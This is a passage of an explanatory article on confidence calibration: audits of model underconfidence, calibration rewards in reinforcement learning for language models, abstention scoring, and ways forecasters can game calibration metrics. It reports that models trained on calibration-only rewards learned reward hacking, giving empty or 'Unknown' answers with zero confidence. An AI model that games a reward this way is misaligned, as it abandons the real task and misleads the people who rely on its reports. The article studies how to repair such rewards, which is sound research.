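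The audit works only if the reference data include enough people from the affected group. Detection became steadily less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that group's cases. An owner who chose the reference data could leave those cases out, so it is safer for the auditor to collect the data independently, although this costs more. Computing the proofs can also be slow. Each case took about 0.4 seconds for the lending model, but more than five minutes for a model that estimated age from photographs of faces.

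Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent either, because models are often underconfident by accident. Rabanser and colleagues say a failure should lead to further investigation.

Passing the audit is also weaker evidence than *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests. That work, which includes this research as a chapter, promises "verifiable assurances that abstention reflects genuine model uncertainty rather than malicious intent". But a model can be calibrated even when it has very little information. If a lender never collected the information needed to judge a group of applicants well, its model would be genuinely uncertain about them and could pass the audit. To find out whether the lender could have done better, an auditor would have to look at what data the lender chose to collect.

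## Do language models exploit rewards for well-judged confidence, and can the rewards be repaired?

A classifier can get a perfect AvU by being wrong and unsure about everything. Language models can behave the same way when developers reward them for stating their confidence accurately. In several experiments, models trained this way stopped giving real answers. The usual repair is to add a reward for right answers that is large enough that trying to answer earns more than not trying, and it has worked in most tests.

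These rewards are used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many responses to a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. For maths problems and factual questions, the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer gets the same reward as "I don't know".

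In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model was right 63 per cent of the time, but almost all its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. An obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence too.

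### Why rewarding calibration alone backfires

Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is then −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals −p(1 − p).

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and negative everywhere in between. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns at best −0.21 on average. A nonsense answer given with a confidence of 0 always earns 0, the same as a right answer given with complete certainty.

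The Brier score is strictly proper, but this property assumes that the event is fixed. A language model chooses its answer, so it also chooses the event that its confidence refers to, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose whether it rains tomorrow. The model can therefore score well by giving a nonsense answer and reporting almost no confidence that it's right.

Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. The model soon gave only empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and ECE were perfect.

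One way to prevent this is to stop the calibration reward from changing the answer. In another run, the team applied the reward only to the part of the response where the model assessed its answer and stated a confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent, and the model's confidence was about right on average (the ECE was 0.08). But its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was only 0.53).

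Another repair is to have the model give a probability to every possible answer. In *SanSi* (2026), the model picks one of several listed options. Its reward is 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. On average, training on this reward lowers the Brier score over all the options. Nonsense answers don't help, because taking probability away from the right option makes the score worse. In three training runs, the ECE was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. Open-ended questions need a different repair because they have no list of options.

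### Adding a reward for right answers

Damani and colleagues give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the earlier proof that the score is proper, so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the model reports its true chance of being right, so honest reporting earns p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right now earns 0.09, and a nonsense answer still earns 0.

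The size of the Brier term matters. If it counts double, honest reporting earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

For a 30 per cent chance, this is −0.12. It is negative whenever p is below one half, so nonsense gets a higher average reward on every question the model is more likely to get wrong than right. With a weight of 1 or less, nonsense never gets a higher average reward than an honest attempt.

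Even the safe version gives a model little incentive to attempt difficult questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 10 per cent adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 when the reward depends on correctness alone.

### How well the repaired reward worked

Damani and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training questions by removing none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each one. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six tasks the models had not trained on, including trivia, maths and graduate-level science.

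| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. The ECE was 0.09 with the new reward and no analysis, and 0.34 when the correctness-only model was asked to write the same kind of analysis.

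The results on unfamiliar tasks are weaker. The ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of the correctness-only model, but it is too large to take the stated confidences literally. When the team sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidences of contradictory answers often added up to more than 1.

Results on a single task can also mislead. The correctness-only model reported 85 to 100 per cent confidence on everything. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it was right about 90 per cent of the time, so it happened to look well calibrated.

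The gains varied with the subject and the starting model. After training on maths problems, the model given the new reward had an ECE of 0.10 on maths tests, compared with 0.26 for the model rewarded only for correctness. A second model trained to judge the answers also reached 0.10, and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.67). On HotpotQA, the new reward lowered OLMo 2's ECE from 0.38 to 0.09, but Qwen3-8B's only from 0.36 to 0.23.

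### Which rewards can a model exploit?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend the analysis to any reward that depends on the stated confidence c and on whether the answer is right. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

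- As confidence rises, right answers earn more and wrong answers earn less.
- Reporting the true chance of being right gives the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward for honest reporting rises with the chance of being right.

The first condition follows from the second. The third is the one that the plain Brier reward fails, and there is a quick way to check it. Honest reporting earns

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p),

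and the slope of V is

f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)].

The expression in brackets is zero because the honest report maximises the expected reward. The slope is therefore f(p) − g(p), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. This difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. So a reward that encourages honest reporting is safe as long as, at the lowest possible confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

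| Reward | Right answer, lowest confidence | Wrong answer, lowest confidence | Honest attempt with a 30% chance | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Brier only | −1 | 0 | −0.21 | No |
| Correctness and Brier | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Correctness and double Brier | −1 | 0 | −0.12 | No |
| Correctness and log | −∞ | 0 | −0.31 | No |
| Correctness and clipped log | 0 | −0.001 | 0.18 | Yes |

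The correctness-only reward never gives a model a reason to answer with nonsense, but it doesn't encourage honest reporting of confidence, because stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

The log reward adds ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If a right answer also earns one point, nonsense given with zero confidence scores higher on average than a real attempt whenever the attempt's chance of being right is below about 65 per cent. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but never removes the problem, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its confidence approaches zero.

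The clipped version limits that penalty. Tan and colleagues had models state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, then converted it to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. They also multiplied the log term by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A right answer with the lowest confidence then receives a reward of exactly 0, slightly more than a wrong answer with the same confidence.

### What the models learned to do

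Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, with four sets of questions. Two were maths sets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. The others were HotpotQA and HotpotQA-Modified, a harder version they made by randomly removing two paragraphs per question.

With the Brier reward alone or the log reward alone, accuracy was at most 0.03 per cent on every set. The mixed rewards had less uniform effects. These are the accuracies on HotpotQA-Modified:

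| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and clipped log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the Brier term reduced the model's right answers by 16 per cent on easy questions and 54 per cent on hard ones, compared with the correctness-only reward. This fits the theory, since the incentive to answer with nonsense is strongest where the chance of success is low. Models trained on exploitable rewards sometimes answered just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues warn that developers might miss this kind of selective failure if overall accuracy rises during training. Training with the clipped log reward produced no sign of the problem.

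The theory identifies which rewards a model could exploit, but not when it will. On BigMath, the double Brier reward barely lowered accuracy, even on hard questions, where the model got 31.9 per cent right, compared with 32.3 per cent for a model rewarded only for correctness. On DeepMath, accuracy under the same reward fell to nearly zero at every level of difficulty, although the model rewarded only for correctness got 53 per cent of the easy questions right.

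One possible explanation is that a model has to know which questions it can answer before it can fail selectively. If a model is right 45 per cent of the time and reports 0.45 for every question, the double Brier reward averages −0.045, so the model would earn more by answering every question with nonsense. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 0.7, the reward averages 0.28.

Damani and colleagues found a similar contrast with the log reward. They built an artificial task with five possible outcomes of unknown probability. The model saw up to five past outcomes and had to predict the next. With the log reward, it almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, and it was never right. With the Brier version, it was right 34.4 per cent of the time. But they had told the model in the instructions for this task that it could give the invalid answer if it was unsure.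 On HotpotQA, accuracy did not collapse with the log reward and was 59.5 per cent.

### Letting a model abstain

A developer can also discourage guessing by letting the model abstain, without asking it for a numerical confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

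They give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test scores errors. A right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold chosen by whoever sets the test. The expected score for answering is

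p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the chance of being right, exceeds the threshold t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9, so nonsense never scores better than abstaining. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 at t = 0.5 and −0.6 at t = 0.75.

Abstaining has an advantage over giving a wrong answer with low stated confidence, because some users ignore the warning. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can have no calibration error while giving only wrong answers, if it states a confidence of 0 for each one.

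But a single threshold can't teach a model to tell a 55 per cent chance from a 95 per cent one. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1 per cent, the same as with their own reward, but its ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.03. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since that training didn't reward the model for stating accurate confidences. They also argue that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, which makes it harder to improve.

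### From many thresholds to an honest confidence

Combining many thresholds produces a reward for stated confidence. Suppose a model states a confidence of c, and the scorer treats it as having answered at every threshold below c and abstained at every threshold above. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the total rewards are

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt.

Honest reporting is the best strategy because answering raises a model's expected score only at thresholds below p. A model that reports less than p is scored as not answering at some of those thresholds, and one that reports more than p is scored as answering at thresholds where answering lowers its expected score.

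With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². Damani and colleagues used this reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting the weaker form of their conditions, which allows ties, is a weighted total of this kind plus a constant that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

The choice of weights determines which mistakes lose the most reward. If the true chance is 0.5, the Brier version deducts 0.16 for reporting either 0.1 or 0.9. Weighting all thresholds equally deducts 0.11 for reporting 0.1 and 0.40 for reporting 0.9, so it punishes overconfidence more. Tan and colleagues trained three small models on rewards across this range. Rewards that punished overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed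 to format its responses correctly.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy. The equal-weight reward meets all three, but with it Qwen 2.5 3B answered only 33.1 per cent of easy DeepMath questions and 29.2 per cent of hard ones correctly, compared with 53.1 and 41.9 per cent when only correctness was rewarded. This result is an exception to Tan and colleagues' description of their safe rewards' accuracies as largely similar to those of the correctness-only reward. The ordinary Brier version lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the same set.

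### Do frontier models abstain when they should?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring rule stated in each question. All four abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, every model's average score was negative, so each would have scored higher by never answering. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, the averages were positive, from 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro.

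The team also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. A company that chose by accuracy would therefore reject the version that made fewer errors.

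The website Live in the Future gives second-hand figures for slightly later models. It lists hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience test of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, so abstaining more often lowers it. The website also calculates that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 false answers for every right one, but this can't be correct, because with 57 per cent of its responses right and 86 per cent of the rest wrong, the ratio is about 0.65. Developers have since released successors to all these models, and the figures may not apply to them.

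OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is true, but the model has to detect when it is likely to be wrong. The negative scores suggest that the models of early 2026 often failed to detect this, or answered anyway.

In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, Burns (2025) raises a different objection to penalties for wrong answers. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.4. One gives the remaining 0.6 to a false answer, and the other gives it to "I don't know". Burns argues that penalty-based scoring ignores this kind of difference, and proposes a score that takes it into account. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what a model has learned, but a penalty for wrong answers still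 measures more directly the harm to someone who sees only the final reply.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would still have to estimate how serious an error would be in an ordinary conversation.

### What the repairs assume

All these rewards depend on a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer but also 20 per cent of wrong ones. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right then has a 44 per cent chance of being accepted, and the model earns the most by stating 44 per cent confidence. It therefore learns to predict whether the grader will accept an answer rather than whether the answer is right.

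If the grader's errors follow a pattern, the model can also get more reward by giving wrong answers that the grader accepts. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in maths. To reduce grading errors, Damani and colleagues trained only on maths problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Few such checks exist for legal advice or medical explanations.

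The proofs also assume that each response contains one answer, which is either right or wrong. A long report might contain 18 true claims and 2 false ones, and readers would learn little about any of them from a single confidence for the whole report. Even short answers can be hard to classify. If a question lacks the information needed to answer it, a developer has to decide whether the model should reply "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues leave this choice, and the question of partial credit, to future work.

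Finally, the proofs describe the strategy that earns the most reward, but training may not find it. The models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters and were trained on a narrow range of tasks. In one run, Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 worked examples with analyses of uncertainty, then trained it on maths problems. This version had the best calibration on maths, with an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was only 43.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent without the examples. The model often worked out the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Telling it not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8 per cent.

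## Is calibration error harder to game?

Calibration error is harder to game than AvU in one respect. It compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, so a model that exaggerates its certainty gets a worse score once the sample is large enough. But a forecaster can still lower the error by misreporting, and in one setting a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can bring it close to zero.

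### Can forecasters doubt their own calibration?

Statisticians were arguing about what calibration proves long before neural networks. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, knowing the weather on all earlier days. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts follow by the laws of probability from one set of beliefs about future weather. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The same is true for any endless series of days picked by a rule that doesn't use the day's own weather, such as all days that follow a rainy one.

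Dawid found this troubling. Suppose it has rained on only 20 per cent of the many days for which the forecaster said 30 per cent. The sensible response is to say 20 per cent in future. But the forecaster already knew this record when choosing 30 per cent this morning, so changing the number would mean giving one event two probabilities on the same information. A coherent forecaster has to attribute even a very long run of bad results to chance. Dawid preferred to treat his own beliefs like a computer system for medical diagnosis, which people modify or discard when it fails. He admitted that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will improve the forecasts.

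In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but wasn't alarmed by it. He argued that coherence is a mild requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent but will soon be proved wrong. The theorem also assumes that people can list in advance everything they might learn and how they would respond to it, and Kadane doubted that anyone could.

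The theorem also depends on feedback. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out that forecasters who don't learn the earlier outcomes expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard those events as independent. Suppose a doctor thinks a new virus is equally likely to put every patient in hospital or none. Without feedback, the doctor's probability for each patient stays at 0.5, but the doctor knows that the frequency will be 0 or 1.

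Dawid had wondered whether some coherent set of beliefs could stay calibrated whatever the weather did. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that none can. In its counterexample, whenever the forecaster says x, it rains with probability x + 0.5 if x is at most 0.5, and with probability 1 − x otherwise. The frequency of rain then differs from the forecast for every value of x. For example, it rains on 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 20 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.8.

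### Buying calibration

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another in the long run, because each is certain of being well calibrated. He also argued that a calibration score is improper in the short run, so it can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe.

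A forecaster can lower their calibration error by misreporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster has said 0.8 on ten days, and it rained on only six of them. The forecaster is then sure of rain on each of the next ten days, and it rains on all ten. Honest forecasts of 1 would leave the first group with a gap of 0.2 and the second with none, for a calibration error of 0.10 over the 20 days. If the forecaster says 0.8 on the last ten days instead, there are 20 forecasts of 0.8 and 16 rainy days, so the calibration error is zero even though the last ten forecasts are worse. The Brier score penalizes this misreporting, because each of those ten forecasts scores 0.04 instead of a perfect 0.

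Dawid had mentioned this kind of cheating and thought it could work only to a limited extent, because the forecasts would not match the frequencies on every subset of days. Anyone who looked at only the last ten days would see forecasts of 0.8 but rain every day.

### Calibration without knowledge

Oakes's rule makes the weather depend on the forecast. In 1998, Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated this as a game between a forecaster and an opponent called Nature, which chooses the weather. Each day has three steps:

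1. The forecaster looks at the record so far and decides how to randomise, for example by saying 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3.
2. Nature, which knows the record and how the forecaster will randomise, chooses rain or no rain.
3. The forecaster draws the forecast, and both players see the forecast and the weather.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the random draw is the only thing Nature can't see in advance. Without it, Nature wins easily by choosing rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and no rain otherwise, so every forecast value is at least 0.5 away from the frequency of rain on the days it was used.

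With randomisation, the forecaster wins. Foster and Vohra proved that some method makes the calibration error as small as the forecaster likes, with probability as close to 1 as desired, on every possible sequence of weather, given enough days. The method uses no meteorology. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short version of the proof:

1. Fix the number of days, and allow only forecasts on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
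2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its plan first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the grid and be almost perfectly calibrated.
3. By the minimax theorem, when one player's loss is the other's gain and both can randomise, it makes no difference to the result which of them reveals a plan first.
4. The forecaster therefore has a randomised plan that does equally well without knowing Nature's plan.

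This proves that a plan exists but doesn't construct it. There are also explicit methods. In one, the forecaster tracks, for each forecast value, the number of rainy days minus the number the forecasts implied. If days with a forecast of 0.4 have had 6 rainy days too many, and days with a forecast of 0.5 have had 3 too few, the forecaster randomises between these two values in the proportions given above.

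If it rains, a forecast of 0.4 increases the surplus to 6.6, while a forecast of 0.5 reduces the shortage to 2.5. If it stays dry, a forecast of 0.4 reduces the surplus to 5.6, while a forecast of 0.5 increases the shortage to 3.5. The sum of the squared tallies was 36 + 9 = 45, and its expected value becomes 45.7 after rain or 45.6 after a dry day, so whether it rains hardly matters. The forecaster can always find two neighbouring forecasts like these, or one whose tally is zero, because a forecast of 0 can't have too few rainy days and a forecast of 1 can't have too many. With a finer grid, the tallies grow more slowly relative to the number of days.

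A good calibration record in this setting is therefore no evidence that the forecaster understands the weather. It doesn't follow that ignorant and informed forecasts are equally useful. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that alternates between dry and rainy days:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 in turn | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 in turn | 0.1 | 0.01 |

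The third forecaster is the only one of the three with poor calibration, but is far more useful than the first.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a classifier that predicts a whole test set at once, because the classifier gets no outcomes to learn from between predictions. But such a classifier can achieve calibration more easily, by giving every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

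### Can any other test detect ignorance?

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that other tests share this weakness with calibration. His result covers any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, provided that someone who reports the true probabilities passes with probability of at least 95 per cent, whatever the true process is. A forecaster who knows the test but not the process can then randomise their forecasts to pass with probability of at least 95 per cent on every sequence of outcomes. The proof again uses the minimax theorem.

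The result also applies to proper scores. Foster and Vohra note that a test could pass forecasters whose log loss is as low as possible, but the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the true process, which nobody knows. We can therefore use proper scores to compare two forecasters, but not to certify a single forecaster.

Each way around the theorem drops one of its assumptions. If one of two competing experts knows the true process, a test that compares them can identify that expert. A test can also rule out some processes in advance, but it then relies on prior knowledge as well as data. The third way is to limit the forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. The test is quick to run, but a forecaster who doesn't know the process could pass it only by factoring such numbers, which probably takes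 an impractical amount of computation.

### Pooling the reports

A forecaster can reduce the measured error on a batch of cases by giving different cases the same probability. Suppose 100 patients have 100 different risks, evenly spaced from 0.4 to 0.6, and a model reports each risk exactly. If the expected calibration error (ECE) compares each distinct report with the outcome frequency among patients who received it, every group contains one patient, so every frequency is 0 or 1. A report of 0.43 is then off by 0.43 or 0.57. The average error is about 0.49, even though every report is correct.

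A second model reports 0.5 for all 100 patients, which puts them in one group. The share who fall ill is usually within a few percentage points of 0.5, and the average error is about 0.04. That is one-twelfth of the first model's error, even though the second model's reports give no information about how patients differ.

Binning helps, because it groups the honest reports too:

| Groups used for the ECE | Patients per group | Honest reports | 0.5 for everyone |
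|---|---|---|---|
| One per distinct report | 1 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Bins of width 0.02 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Bins of width 0.1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| A single bin | 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

(The last column assumes that all reports of 0.5 share a bin, as they must.)

In general, with n cases spread over m bins, the honest model's error from chance alone is proportional to √(m/n), while the constant model's is proportional to 1/√n (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*). The honest model therefore scores worse whenever its reports fill more than one bin. Using a single bin removes this disadvantage but hides real miscalibration, because reports that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

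Even a miscalibrated model can score better than the honest one. A model that reports 0.55 for everyone is off by 0.05 on average, but its measured calibration error is expected to be about 0.06, less than half the honest model's 0.13 with bins of width 0.02.

Pooling also never increases calibration error. If a model replaces all its reports with their average, the new gap is at most the weighted average of the old gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this holds for every calibration measure known before theirs, and for every set of outcomes, not just on average.

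### A truthful measure for batches

A truthful calibration measure has its lowest expected value when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve, as the Brier score does, but a calibration measure should also be complete and sound. It is complete if the expected error of a calibrated forecaster shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and sound if the expected error of a miscalibrated forecaster doesn't. The Brier score isn't complete, because a forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 however many times it is tossed.

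Nika Haghtalab and colleagues began the search for such measures in 2024, with forecasts made one at a time. Their measure calculates a smoothed calibration error on a random sample of the days. It is approximately truthful, meaning an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error any strategy could achieve.

Hartline and colleagues found an exactly truthful measure for batches. The forecaster has to report every probability before seeing any outcome, and the outcomes have to be independent. Their averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB, works as follows:

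1. Choose a cut-off between 0 and 1 at random, and split the cases into those with reports below it and the rest.
2. In each group, add up the reports minus the outcomes, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by n², where n is the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

To see why this is truthful, take any group of cases with reports r, true probabilities p and outcomes y. Because the outcomes are independent, their variances add up, and

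E[(Σ(r − y))²] = (Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero for honest reports. The second doesn't depend on the reports, and its sum over the groups is the same however the cases are grouped. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by changing the groups.

The usual squared version of ECE rewards pooling because it divides each group's squared total by the size of the group. For the 100 patients in ten bins, honest reports have an expected squared error of about 0.025, and reporting 0.5 for everyone lowers it to 0.0025. Without the division, both strategies get 0.0025.

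ATB therefore doesn't penalize honest reports, but it barely rewards more informative ones. If the 100 patients are a random sample from a population with risks spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected ATB is 0.00247 for honest reports and 0.00250 for a constant 0.5. The small difference is reasonable for a calibration measure, since both models are calibrated, but a buyer choosing between them would still need a proper score.

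The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose the two cases are opponents in a tennis match, so exactly one will win, and their chances are 0.4 and 0.6. Honest reports have an expected ATB of 0.024, because some cut-offs put the players in different groups. If the forecaster reports 0.5 for both, the players always fall in the same group, their errors cancel, and ATB is zero.

### More than two classes

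Lu and colleagues extend the method to tasks with several classes, again for batches of independent cases. They apply it to each class in turn, or to the whole predictive distribution at once.

Confidence needs more care because the model chooses which class its confidence refers to, so it can again improve its score by giving a worse answer and reporting low confidence. Suppose that in a ten-class task the true probabilities are 0.5 for one class, 0.1 for a second and 0.05 for each of the other eight. A model that predicts the first class with confidence 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance term in the formula. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly, with slightly more on the second class, has a confidence of about 0.1 and is right 10 per cent of the time. It is just as well calibrated as the first model but adds only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

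Lu and colleagues fix this by adding the error rate divided by n. The two contributions become 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 and 0.09 + 0.9 = 0.99, so the better answer now contributes less. The extra term is at most 1/n, so it approaches zero as n grows.

They also compared versions of an image classifier trained on different parts of CIFAR-100. When they changed the number of bins from 2,000 to 5, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed with the usual confidence-based error but stayed the same with the truthful errors.

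### Why exact truthfulness fails in sequence

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasts are made one at a time, no calibration measure can be exactly truthful while also being complete and sound, even if the outcomes are independent. The forecaster in this setting knows the true process and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Two recent manuscripts by Dewasurendra reach related conclusions.

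Even ATB can be gamed when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.5 on the first day and is certain on the second. The forecaster honestly says 0.5, and the first day is dry. If the forecaster then honestly says 1, ATB is 0.0625. If the forecaster says 0.5 again, ATB is zero, because it rained on one of the two days with a forecast of 0.5. In a batch, the forecaster would have to choose the second forecast before knowing that the first day was dry, and so couldn't use that outcome to adjust it.

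The general proof compares two sources of forecasts and outcomes. In the first, the forecast is always 0.5, and it rains half the time. In the second, the forecast is 0.5 on dry days and 1 on rainy days, which is miscalibrated because it never rains after a forecast of 0.5. Over a long enough record, a complete and sound measure must give the second source a higher expected error.

We can change a record from the first source into one from the second, one day at a time. At least one of these changes must raise the expected error. The two versions of that day differ only if it rains, when one forecast is 0.5 and the other is 1. So there must be some history after which, on a day when rain is certain, saying 0.5 gives a lower expected error than the honest forecast of 1. A forecaster who lies only after that history has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

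The history may be extremely rare, so the gain may be tiny. For T days, the proof guarantees a gain of only 2^(2−T)/T times the difference in expected error between the two sources. For 100 days, that factor is about 3 × 10⁻³². Gokul and colleagues also show that measures can be very close to truthful. They start with a smoothed calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, replace any negative result with zero and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The ratio of an honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error then approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of days grows.

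The results fit together once the settings are clear:

| When the forecaster reports | Outcomes | Complete and sound measures |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability before any outcome | Independent | Exactly truthful ones exist |
| One at a time, after seeing earlier outcomes | Independent or not | None is exactly truthful, but some come very close |

Most tests of classifiers belong in the first row, as long as their cases are independent, and a weather service belongs in the second. In both rows, "truthful" means that a forecaster who knows the probabilities has no reason to hide them, though the measure can't supply them to a forecaster who doesn't know them.

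### Calibration within groups

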